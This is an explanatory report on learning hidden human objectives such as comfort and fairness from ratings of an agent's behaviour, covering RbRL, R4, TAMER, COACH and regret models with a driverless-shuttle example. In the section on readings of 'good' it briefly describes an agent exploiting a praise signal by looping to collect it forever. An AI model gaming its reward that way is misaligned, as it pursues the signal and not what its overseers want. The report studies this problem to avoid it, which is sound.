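# Inferring Hidden Human Objectives, Such as Comfort and Fairness, from Ratings of an Agent's Behaviour

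## Hidden objectives, reward weights and ratings

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that works out what people want from an agent by studying how they react to its behaviour. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to favour those that bring more reward. Somebody has to define that reward beforehand, which is easy for a board game, where the agent can get a point for a win. Driving a car or controlling a robotic arm is harder, as *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) points out, because users may struggle to describe such tasks as a reward at all. Passengers can recognise a rough ride, for example, but few could say how much jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) they would accept to arrive a minute sooner.

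A latent objective is something a person cares about in an agent's behaviour but never gives to the agent directly, typically comfort or fairness. One way to infer latent objectives is to ask for ratings. A person watches a piece of behaviour and rates it bad, neutral or good, the agent updates its estimate of what that person values, and the process repeats with new behaviour. Most of the agents are vehicles, robots or simulated characters. Chatbot developers use a similar method, but they usually ask people to pick the better of two answers.

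### A shuttle joins a queue

Suppose a driverless shuttle has to merge into a line of slow cars. Its engineers score each merge from 0 to 1 on progress, comfort and fairness.

| Trajectory | What the shuttle does | Progress | Comfort | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pushes in | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | Waits and moves smoothly | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| C | Brakes hard to let others pass | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

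A trajectory is the record of the states the shuttle passed through and the actions it took, and a segment is a short piece of one. The shuttle's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The rule may involve chance. For example, when a gap is closing ahead, the shuttle might brake with probability 0.7 and hold its speed with probability 0.3. Progress, comfort and fairness are features, which are measurable properties of behaviour. On a real vehicle they would be based on cruder quantities, such as metres gained, jerk and the seconds other drivers lose.

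A reward function turns the features into a single number. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

R = w₁·progress + w₂·comfort + w₃·fairness

The reward weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the shuttle's priorities. A reward function scores every step, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of those rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. If the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, the return is the same weighted sum of the feature totals, so one score per feature is enough to compare whole merges. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this form, with a weight vector multiplying the features of a trajectory.

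Different weights pick different winners.

| Weights (progress, comfort, fairness) | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.35 | A |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.47 | B |
| 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.84 | C |

Only the proportions of the three weights affect the ranking, so doubling all three doesn't change it. B ranks first for nearly four fifths of the possible ways to divide the weight. C ranks first much less often, since it beats B only when fairness has more than two thirds of the total weight and comfort has almost none.

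The weighted sum also assumes that any objective can be traded off against any other, so enough progress can make up for any amount of unfairness. It cannot represent the view of a passenger who thinks pushing in is never acceptable. Many recent systems replace the sum with a neural network, which can represent such a limit but has no short list of weights to inspect. It is also unclear whether the passenger has a stable reward function. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, concede that a true reward function might not exist for subjective and possibly inconsistent judgements, such as aesthetic ones. Most of the methods assume one anyway, because otherwise the agent would have nothing to estimate.

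### What a person can tell the agent

Ratings are one of several ways people can convey what they want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes most of them with one model. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the person is more likely to choose an option the higher its reward. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Choices are random when β = 0, and errors become very rare as β grows.

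In a pairwise preference, the passenger judges which of two pieces of behaviour is better, here the two trajectories on the screen. With equal weights, B scores 0.23 higher than A, and for β = 10 the formula gives a 91 per cent chance that the passenger picks B. If the passenger never errs, choosing B over A means that 0.5·w₂ + 0.6·w₃ is at least 0.4·w₁. This inequality divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary, and the learner discards every set of weights on the side that violates it.

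A demonstration is more demanding than a comparison. The passenger drives the merge, and the learner assumes that this trajectory is at least as good as any other the passenger could have driven. One demonstration therefore amounts to many comparisons. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot crossing a room with a rug. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal can show that the person dislikes the robot walking on the rug, but it reveals nothing about the goal. A demonstration gives the robot information about both. However, the person must be able to do the task, and must do it the way they would want a machine to. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often do not.

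With a correction, the passenger improves on what the shuttle did, for instance by softening the braking in C while still letting the others pass. With a robot arm, a person can do this physically by pushing the arm to where it should have been. The learner then treats the corrected trajectory as better than the original, but it learns mostly about trajectories similar to that one.

A rating is a person's judgement of one piece of behaviour on a fixed scale, with no alternative shown for comparison. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) number the n rating classes from 0 to n − 1. With three classes, 0 might mean "bad", 1 "neutral" and 2 "good".

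Suppose the shuttle has so far discovered only A and C. A passenger with equal weights slightly prefers A, at 0.50 to 0.47, and a system that asks for preferences stores "A over C", just as it would if both merges had been excellent. With a rating scale, the passenger can mark both as bad, which gives the learner a reason to look for something like B. White and colleagues argue that a preference learner is therefore more likely to get stuck on mediocre behaviour. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) observe in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that adding an "equally good" button does not solve the problem, since two poor trajectories can be equally good. Ratings can also provide more information per answer, with up to about 1.6 bits from a choice among three classes, compared with at most one bit from a strict preference.

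However, ratings can be inconsistent. In a comparison, a person judges each option against the other, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a rating has no such reference point, so the person has to keep the scale steady. They might rate the same behaviour "neutral" on Monday and "bad" on Friday. Participants in White and colleagues' study described giving ratings as less demanding and less frustrating than giving preferences, but ratings that take little effort can still be inconsistent.

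No type of feedback works best in every environment. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained agents on six types in ten simulated environments, including a highway merge and a roundabout. Judgements about clusters of similar states and actions generally did best, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Simulated raters generated all of the feedback from a known reward function, so the results show how much a learner can extract from each type when the person's behaviour matches the model.

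### Order without distance

Rating scales of this kind are ordinal, meaning they rank behaviour without specifying the distance between ranks. "Good" is above "neutral" and "neutral" is above "bad", but the two gaps need not be equal, even if a programmer stores the classes as 2, 1 and 0.

Suppose a passenger rates C (hard braking) bad, A (pushing in) neutral and B (waiting) good. Two different sets of weights fit these ratings perfectly. Equal weights give C, A and B returns of 0.47, 0.50 and 0.73, so pushing in is hardly better than hard braking. Weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give returns of 0.32, 0.63 and 0.69, so pushing in is almost as good as waiting.

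The difference matters once the shuttle finds a new manoeuvre. Suppose the new manoeuvre, D, is a merge that pushes in just as A does, but smoothly, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Equal weights give D 0.60, well below B, while the other weights give it 0.75, above B's 0.69. So two shuttles, each trained on a reward function that agrees with everything the passenger said, would behave differently in traffic.

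Kharyal and colleagues define this set of candidates precisely as every reward function the learner can represent that gives each trajectory a higher return than any trajectory in a lower rating class. They prove that their training method keeps exactly this set if the person has a fixed reward function and rates without error. A learner needs more ratings or extra assumptions to shrink the set further. Many methods implicitly make an assumption through the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. For example, a squared error on the class numbers treats the steps between classes as equal, while an ordinary classification loss, according to *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025), ignores even the order of the classes.

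The distance between the values of outcomes matters most when outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which a safe action always brings 0 and a risky one brings either a loss of 10 or a win, with even odds. People who compare the outcomes will always rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. That ranking is the same whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only at 11. A shuttle edging into a narrow gap faces the same kind of bet, and the order of outcomes is not enough to decide whether it should go. The decision requires a scale that also measures the distances between outcomes, which economists call a cardinal utility, as opposed to an ordinal one.

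### Three readings of "good"

So far, this report has treated a rating as representing the return of the segment the person watched, as White and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues do. Earlier researchers, who worked with people pressing a button while the agent was still moving, interpreted the feedback in other ways.

The oldest approach treated the button press as the reward itself and used it in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This often went wrong because an agent that maximises praise may find a loop in which it can collect praise forever. Similarly, a shuttle that earned a point for every car it let in might never merge.

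*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which avoids this problem by interpreting the trainer's signal differently. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers an action's consequences when judging it. Each button press is therefore a direct label on what the agent has just done, and the agent doesn't need to add up future praise. The TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's approval for each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It learns nothing when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. The label approximates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) calls this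 interpretation policy-independent, because the policy in Q is the one the trainer has in mind, regardless of what the agent is currently doing.

COACH, from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, drops that independence. Here feedback measures improvement over the agent's current policy. The technical name for the quantity is the advantage:

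advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected return from state s under the agent's current policy, and Q is now also defined for that policy. An action earns praise for being better than what the agent usually does, even if it is far from ideal, and the praise fades as the agent comes to choose that action regularly. COACH adjusts the policy directly, in proportion to the feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges when the feedback equals the advantage.

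The shuttle example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the passenger's weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which makes A worth 0.40, C 0.57 and B 0.77. The shuttle has pushed in all week, but today it brakes hard and lets two cars pass, and the passenger presses "good".

- Read as return, the press means that the whole segment deserves a high total. C has a great deal of fairness and very little comfort, so the learner raises the weight on fairness and lowers the one on comfort.
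- Read as TAMER reads it, the press means that braking was a good action in that situation. The shuttle will brake again in similar situations, and it learns no weights that would explain why.
- Read as COACH reads it, the press means that braking beat the shuttle's usual conduct, by 0.57 − 0.40 = 0.17. Once the shuttle has learned to wait smoothly, the same braking would score 0.57 − 0.77 = −0.20, and the passenger should press "bad".

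Suppose the passenger rates improvement, but the learner interprets the ratings as measuring return. After some weeks, the shuttle waits smoothly every time and the passenger has got used to it, so they rate B "neutral". The learner has already recorded C as "good", so it must find weights that put C above B. This requires giving fairness more than two thirds of the total weight, whereas the passenger gives it half. The shuttle therefore learns to brake hard for everyone, even though both ratings were sincere.

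Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but they had not tested it. MacGlashan and colleagues did, using a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. Online participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the last round, every group saw the dog take the same passable route, a detour that avoided the green squares. The median rating for the first step of this route was +24 among participants who had seen the dog behave badly, −23.5 among those who had seen it behave passably, and −18 among those who had seen it behave well.

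The change in sign is hard to reconcile with the view that ratings don't depend on the agent's current policy. However, the effect in the bad-dog group was modest, with a mean of 9.8 and a standard deviation of 22.2. The participants also knew that they were training an animal and that the goal was for it to improve. People who rate recorded clips of a stranger's shuttle may apply a more consistent standard.

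MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the two algorithms on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts. In one constructed scenario, a reward made TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer had rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and later rewarded it once for doing so again. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the reward for staying, and the robot drove off. One of the researchers did the training, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

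The field has since moved on from both algorithms to learning explicit reward functions from stored segments, but the ambiguity they exposed remains. Zhang and colleagues report that the algorithms' convergence depends critically on whether trainers give the kind of feedback the algorithm assumes, and that instructions alone can change which kind trainers give. In one experiment they describe, researchers told trainers that the agent would interpret silence either as approval or as disapproval, and what the trainers meant by silence changed to match. Kharyal and colleagues allow for changing standards by letting rating classes split and merge while the agent trains.

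### Preferences that track regret

Interpreting a rating as a measure of a segment's return is a problem even when the person's standard stays the same. A segment usually ends partway through the activity, and its return includes only the rewards up to that point.

Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER, later studied this for pairwise preferences with four other researchers. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because the car has not hit anything yet, but almost anyone would prefer the second.

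Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have certain outcomes, it works out as

regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the return that an optimal policy would collect from a given state onwards. Driving at the wall throws away nearly all of the value that the car had at the start, so its regret is large. A segment made up only of optimal actions has a regret of zero. The idea is a cousin of COACH, since regret is the advantage summed over the segment with its sign reversed, except that the benchmark is the best policy instead of the agent's current one.

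Knox and colleagues compared how well the regret and summed-reward models predicted 1,812 preferences from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid of roads, coins, roadblocks and sheep. On their error measure, where lower is better, a coin toss scores 0.69, summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. This means that summed reward typically gave a probability of about 54 per cent to the choice the person made, and regret about 57 per cent. Regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. The regret model had a practical advantage when data were scarce. It led to a near-optimal policy more often with batches of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, while both models always led to one with batches of about 180 or more.

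Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a passenger's ratings. The researchers had taught the participants the van's reward function beforehand, in dollars, so the objective was not hidden. They also asked for preferences, and did not test whether a rating of "bad" or "good" for a single clip also tracks regret. The wall example gives some reason to expect that it does. For whole merges, the distinction between regret and return hardly matters, because two trajectories that start from the same state and run to the end of the task have the same ranking by either measure, at least when outcomes are certain. The rankings can differ when a designer cuts the clips short, for example after the shuttle has darted for the gap but before the driver behind has had to brake.

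## Learning a reward function from rated behaviour

A passenger who rates a merge "good" has judged a whole segment of driving, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for every step. Rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), developed by White and colleagues, trains a neural network to predict the reward at each step, adjusting it until the predicted rewards would explain the ratings. The method assumes that the rater's standard doesn't change.

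### From rewards to rating classes

The network takes the state and action at one step and outputs a reward. RbRL adds these up to get the segment's predicted return, R̂. This number has no fixed scale, so RbRL rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

R̃ = (R̂ − min R̂) / (max R̂ − min R̂)

The minimum and maximum are taken over all the segments the passenger has rated, so the worst segment gets 0 and the best gets 1, even if the passenger hated them all.

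To predict ratings from returns, RbRL also needs boundaries between the classes. It sorts the rated segments by predicted return and places the boundaries so that each class contains as many segments as the person put in it.

Suppose a passenger has rated ten merges as bad, neutral or good, and the network currently gives those merges returns of 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 1. If the passenger is strict and rated five merges bad, three neutral and two good, the boundary between bad and neutral falls halfway between the fifth and sixth returns, at 0.32, and the boundary between neutral and good falls halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.70. A lenient passenger who rated two merges bad, three neutral and five good would get boundaries of 0.085 and 0.32. A merge with a return of 0.45 therefore counts as neutral for the strict passenger and good for the lenient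 one. At this stage, only the class sizes have to match the passenger's ratings. The network may still have the wrong merges in each class, which the rest of the procedure corrects.

RbRL next converts the return into a probability for each rating class i:

Q(i) = exp(−k(R̃ − Bᵢ)(R̃ − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R̃ − Bⱼ)(R̃ − Bⱼ₊₁))

Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of the class. The product of the two brackets is negative when the return lies between them and positive when it lies outside, so the class that contains the return gets the highest probability. The constant k represents how consistent the rater is, and a larger k gives sharper predictions. With boundaries at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 and k = 30, the formula gives these probabilities:

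| Normalised return | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A return of 0.5 is in the middle of the neutral band, so a neutral rating is almost certain. A return of 0.7 is only just above the band, so a neutral rating still has a one-in-three chance under the model.

The loss is the cross-entropy, which for each segment is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the rating the person chose. A segment with a return of 0.7 adds 0.4 to the loss if the person rated it good, 1.1 if they rated it neutral and 8.4 if they rated it bad. Training lowers the total loss by changing the rewards that the network predicts for individual steps. If sharp braking occurs in many segments rated bad and few rated good, its predicted reward falls, even though nobody identified braking as the problem.

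A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the learned rewards, the policy produces new segments, and the person rates some of them. In their simulated experiments, White and colleagues trained several networks on the same ratings and selected for rating the segments whose predicted returns varied most across the networks.

As in the worked figures, an error of two classes gives a much larger loss in RbRL than an error of one, because RbRL derives all the class probabilities from a single number on a line. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* criticises cross-entropy for ignoring the order of the classes. Cross-entropy by itself does depend only on the probability of the chosen class, but the criticism is too strong for RbRL.

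In this example, "neutral" is most probable at the middle of its band, as White and colleagues state of every class, but the probability of "good" keeps rising, from 0.97 at the middle of its band to over 0.99 at a return of 1. With fixed boundaries, training therefore pushes the returns of good segments towards 1, those of bad segments towards 0 and those of neutral segments towards the centre. Two merges rated neutral end up with similar returns even if the passenger thought one of them was nearly good.

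The best value of k is uncertain. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried values from 0.1 to 10 with simulated ratings and recommend about 1. At k = 1, a return of 0.5 gives the three classes probabilities of 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, so the model hardly distinguishes them. Training then does little more than raise the returns of good segments and lower those of bad ones. The choice of k often made little difference. For a walking figure with six rating classes, for example, average scores ranged only from 912 to 931.

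### First tests with walking figures and 20 people

None of the experiments described here concerns comfort or fairness. Most of the agents are simulated bodies that learn to walk, run, swim or reach for a target, and the researchers usually scored the policies with the simulator's own reward function. This makes it easy to tell whether a method worked, but it also means that the raters were judging things like speed, which anyone can see in a two-second video. A video may not show a passenger's discomfort or the delay to a driver three cars back.

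White and colleagues started with simulated raters and two tasks, Walker (a two-legged figure) and Quadruped (a four-legged one). They compared RbRL with a method that learns from pairwise preferences, using 1,000 answers for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped. On Walker, RbRL outperformed the preference method with five or six rating classes. On Quadruped, it did so with two or three classes, but adding more made it worse. They suspect that the simulated rater's thresholds caused this, because they had set them by dividing the maximum possible reward into equal bands.

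To find out how many classes suit a human rater, one of the researchers rated a running figure, Cheetah, on scales of two to eight classes. Scales of three to seven classes led to better policies than those of two or eight. This is plausible, because a person using eight classes has to remember what separates a 5 from a 6. However, each setting had only three runs, and the rater had helped design the method.

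The user study had 20 participants who were new to the tasks. Seven worked with Cheetah, seven with Swimmer, and six with Hopper, a one-legged figure they taught to do a backflip. Each participant spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving preferences, in random order, on videos one to two seconds long. They averaged 14.03 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 preferences. On Cheetah, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two videos often looked very similar. But each preference covers two videos, so participants judged more videos a minute when comparing (about 17) than when rating (about 14).

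The study used only two rating classes, "bad" and "good", so each rating carried at most one bit, the same as a preference. It didn't test finer scales, which are one of the main arguments for ratings.

With the same amount of human time, ratings led to policies that scored about as well as those from preferences, or better. Results varied a lot between participants: one person's ratings produced a Cheetah that finished with a score below −10, while most of the others finished above 20. White and colleagues suggest that some participants hadn't understood the task, and they separately plotted the three most successful participants in each environment. Ratings beat preferences throughout that plot. But picking raters by their results leaves out the people for whom the method failed, and a shuttle operator can't choose passengers that way. Ratings also did better than preferences when an author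 acted as the expert rater, but each method was run only once on each task.

The simulator has no score for a backflip, so White and colleagues compared videos of the best policy from each method and judged that the one trained on ratings was closer to the backflip they had in mind. In the questionnaires, participants thought they had done better with ratings but liked the two methods equally. The study had six or seven people per task, and it provides good evidence that ratings are quicker to give but only weak evidence that they produce better policies.

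### Ranking returns instead of sorting them into bands

Kharyal and colleagues designed Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4) to work without boundaries. At each training step, R4 draws one random trajectory from every rating class, such as one bad, one neutral and one good. The network predicts each trajectory's return, and R4 ranks these returns from 0 upwards. If the reward function orders the trajectories as the person did, the ranks match the ratings. The loss is the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

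Suppose the three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but their predicted returns rank them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 2/3

The learner has ranked the bad trajectory above the neutral one. Training raises the predicted return of the neutral trajectory and lowers that of the bad one until their order reverses and the loss falls to zero.

Ordinary ranks would not work with the usual training algorithms, which rely on how a small change in a return affects the loss, because such a change usually leaves the ranks unchanged. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which vary smoothly with the returns. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and Kharyal and colleagues give soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. R4 repeats the draw 64 times for each update so that the result doesn't depend too much on which trajectories are drawn.

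Two trajectories from the same class never appear in the same draw, so R4 doesn't constrain their relative order. RbRL instead pulls their predicted returns together. According to Proposition 1 in Kharyal and colleagues' paper, if the ratings contain no noise, the person's true reward function always minimises the R4 loss but not necessarily the RbRL loss. Suppose the true returns of two neutral merges are 0.5 and 0.6. With boundaries at ⅓ and ⅔ and k = 30, RbRL assigns the second merge a loss of 0.24, which would drop to 0.07 if a reward function wrongly gave it a return of 0.5. That reward function can therefore achieve a lower loss than the true one.

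Theorem 1 is the earlier result that R4 keeps exactly the reward functions that fit the order of the ratings. The proof assumes a fixed reward function, error-free ratings, a network that can represent the person's reward function, and soft ranks that equal the ordinary ranks.

A second theorem relaxes the last assumption by allowing each soft rank to be off by less than (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2), where n is the number of classes. The limit is about 0.45 for three classes and 0.31 for ten. The soft ranks in the example above are off by as much as 0.7, so the theorem would not cover them. With lighter smoothing, however, the ranking algorithm returned exact ranks in the samples that Kharyal and colleagues print.

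The theorems guarantee that R4 won't rule out the true reward function, but R4 may still choose a different one that gives the same order, as the two sets of shuttle weights did in the earlier example.

Kharyal and colleagues first compared R4 with RbRL on fixed sets of trajectories with simulated ratings and equal-sized rating classes. They trained five agents per method and tested whether the methods differed significantly in final return and in the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns faster.

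| Task | Final return, R4 | Final return, RbRL | p-value, final return | p-value, area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (a jointed arm) | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.311 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

R4 had the higher average in every comparison, and in each task one of the two differences was significant at the 5 per cent level. The main text reports that the advantage was significant at p < 0.03 in every task, but the Reacher figures don't support this.

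In a second set of experiments, the agent kept learning while a simulated rater judged its recent behaviour. These experiments compared R4 with RbRL and three preference-based methods. R4 had the highest average final return in five of six tasks, and RbRL narrowly beat it in the sixth, quadruped running. Kharyal and colleagues report significantly higher final returns than every rival in four tasks and significantly faster learning in three. However, the differences in area under the curve in their appendix meet their threshold of p < 0.0125 against all four rivals in only one task, Humanoid-stand. The p-values for final returns also look too small for five runs per method. They match the reported averages and spreads only if each test used about 50 values per method, and values from the same run aren't independent.

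Some differences are so large that the exact p-value hardly matters. On Humanoid-stand, for example, R4 averaged 537 and no competing method averaged more than 31. On the two quadruped tasks, however, the results don't show a clear difference between R4 and RbRL.

### Eight people with their own scales

Kharyal and colleagues also ran a study with eight participants. Seven rated videos of Reacher and six rated videos of Hopper, this time hopping forward; some did both. Participants could use as many classes as they liked, skip any video they were unsure about, and add a class below the lowest if they saw worse behaviour. The researchers trained reward functions on 100 ratings per person and task.

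The participants used between 4 and 12 classes, averaging more than six in both tasks. They filled the classes very unevenly, and some put only one trajectory in a class. They also often gave different ratings to trajectories that had similar scores in the simulator, which a simulated rater would never do. The differences could be mistakes, or the participants could have cared about something that the simulator doesn't measure. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, though the answer matters to anyone trying to learn a latent objective.

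Policies trained with R4 ended with an average return of −27.7 on Reacher and 1,410 on Hopper, compared with −44.6 and 724 for RbRL. Both differences were significant at p < 0.006. On Reacher, R4 did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. Letting people choose their own scales, with up to 12 classes, probably contributed to R4's advantage, because in a separate test on Reacher the number of classes strongly affected RbRL but had little effect on R4. Still, these were the scales people chose when they were free to do so.

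Participants reported a low average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Three of the eight participants never filled in the workload survey because the researchers introduced it partway through. Seven of the eight had a background in AI or another area of computing.

The raters had also received quite detailed guidance. For Reacher, they were told to prefer slow, controlled movements to fast, unstable ones, and staying near the target to reaching it and leaving again. This guidance makes the ratings easier to interpret, but it means the raters were largely applying a standard that someone had already put into words, whereas passengers rating comfort would have to rely on their own.

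### Two variants of the original method

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* keeps the RbRL loss and adds a regression loss, on the theory that people both sort behaviour into categories and measure it against an internal standard. The method converts each rating into a target return,

target = log(1 + α × the rating summed over the steps of the segment)

and penalises the squared distance between the target and the predicted return. With α = 0.5 and segments of 50 steps, the targets for bad, neutral and good are about 0, 3.3 and 3.9. This makes the step from bad to neutral nearly five times as large as the step from neutral to good. Nothing in the ratings supports that ratio, which comes entirely from the logarithm.

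The total loss combines the two parts:

L = L₁/(2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + L₂/(2λ₂²) + log λ₂

L₁ is the classification loss and L₂ the regression loss. The learner adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ during training. For a given L₁, the total loss is lowest when λ₁² = L₁, and the same holds for λ₂ and L₂, so each part's weight tends towards being inversely proportional to its loss. The weights therefore reflect how well each part fits and give little information about how the person arrived at the ratings.

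The combined loss consistently did better than RbRL in six control tasks, with 2,000 simulated ratings and ten runs per setting. With a suitable number of classes, it also did better than an agent that learned from the simulator's reward. That comparison favours the combined loss, because it uses the best of five settings for the number of classes, chosen after the results were known.

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, use the rated segments twice. They train a reward function with RbRL, and then also push the policy directly away from behaviour that received low ratings. For every class except the highest, they fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the rated trajectories and measure how far the policy's current behaviour is from it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical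 and grows as they separate. The lowest class has a weight of 1, the next 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on, so the policy moves furthest from the worst behaviour. (The update rule as printed has a minus sign in front of the divergences, which would pull the policy towards the bad behaviour. The description makes it clear that the opposite is intended.)

This version scored higher than RbRL in 22 of 24 comparisons across six control tasks and four class settings. The exceptions were Quadruped and a finger-spinning task, both with three classes. The most striking improvement, 226 per cent on Quadruped with five classes, is doubtful. Its score, 742.05 ± 50.99, is identical to the Walker score with four classes, probably because of a copying error.

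Training a policy to avoid resembling any behaviour rated below the top class may suit a walking robot better than a shuttle. A merge that a passenger rates "neutral" can be nearly the same as a good one except for a single jolt. A reward function learned from many rated merges might isolate the jolt, but a penalty for resembling neutral merges also penalises their good parts.

### When nearly everything is bad

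RbRL usually collects its ratings near the start of training, when the policy is still close to random and the agent behaves badly most of the time, so the ratings are mostly "bad". White and colleagues list this class imbalance as a limitation of RbRL. Rose and colleagues give this imbalance as the reason that adding rating classes sometimes lowers performance.

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, explain why training fails when some ratings are rare. Training uses small random batches, and implementations usually recompute the class boundaries for each one. If one segment in a hundred is good, a batch of 64 contains no good segments about half of the time. When every rating in a batch is "bad", the "bad" class takes up the whole range from 0 to 1, and the boundaries no longer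 separate the classes. The network learns to predict "bad" for every segment, which is usually correct but doesn't show the policy which behaviour is better. Preferences suffer less from this problem because every comparison marks one segment as better than the other.

Luu and colleagues include segments from every class in each batch and give rare classes more weight in the loss. They also replace cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, which is 2 × (1 − the probability of the chosen class) for each segment, because cross-entropy is very sensitive to mistaken ratings. In the earlier example, a segment with a return of 0.7 had a cross-entropy loss of 0.4 if the person rated it good and 8.4 if they rated it bad, about 20 times as much. With the absolute error, the losses are 0.7 and 2.0, so one careless "bad" has much less influence.

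In tests on three simulated robot-arm tasks, the balanced batches and the absolute error both improved on the original RbRL, and the absolute error made the bigger difference. However, the ratings came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an AI model that can interpret images. Luu and colleagues chose the absolute error because such models sometimes misreport what an image shows. People make different mistakes, so the absolute error may not help as much with human ratings.

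The same experiments suggest that the best number of classes depends on the task. Two classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where the puck is either in or not, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be half open. Four did worse on both tasks. Comfort is more like the drawer task, because a ride can be partly comfortable.

R4 avoids batches with missing classes because it always draws one trajectory from each class. But this gives a rare class as much influence as a common one. If a participant gave the top rating to only one trajectory, that trajectory appears in every draw, so an accidental rating there matters far more than one among fifty trajectories rated bad.

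Kharyal and colleagues also change the rating classes during training. In the Walker task, where returns run up to 1,000, their simulated rater starts with 16 classes, eight of which cover returns below 100. After the first 40 ratings it switches to ten classes, with three below 100. The finer classes at the low end give the learner useful distinctions early on, when all the behaviour is poor. It is unclear whether a person could reliably tell eight levels of such poor walking apart.

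### Raters whose standards change

RbRL applies a single set of boundaries to all of a person's ratings, and R4's guarantee requires ratings without mistakes. But MacGlashan and colleagues found in their virtual-dog experiment that people rate the same action differently depending on how the dog behaved before. How much this harms either method depends on whether the resulting errors cancel out.

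Kharyal and colleagues show that, with noisy ratings, R4's expected loss is lowest when a trajectory's rank equals its average rating. R4 can therefore still recover the right order if better trajectories receive higher ratings on average. In a test on the inverted double pendulum, they moved randomly chosen ratings up or down by one class. R4 performed about as well when 80 per cent of the ratings were selected for this change as RbRL did when 10 per cent were.

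A change in standards is harder to correct because the errors are all in the same direction. In the earlier example of the passenger who got used to smooth waiting, hard braking gets the higher average rating. R4 will therefore rank it first, and more ratings of the same kind will reinforce this mistake.

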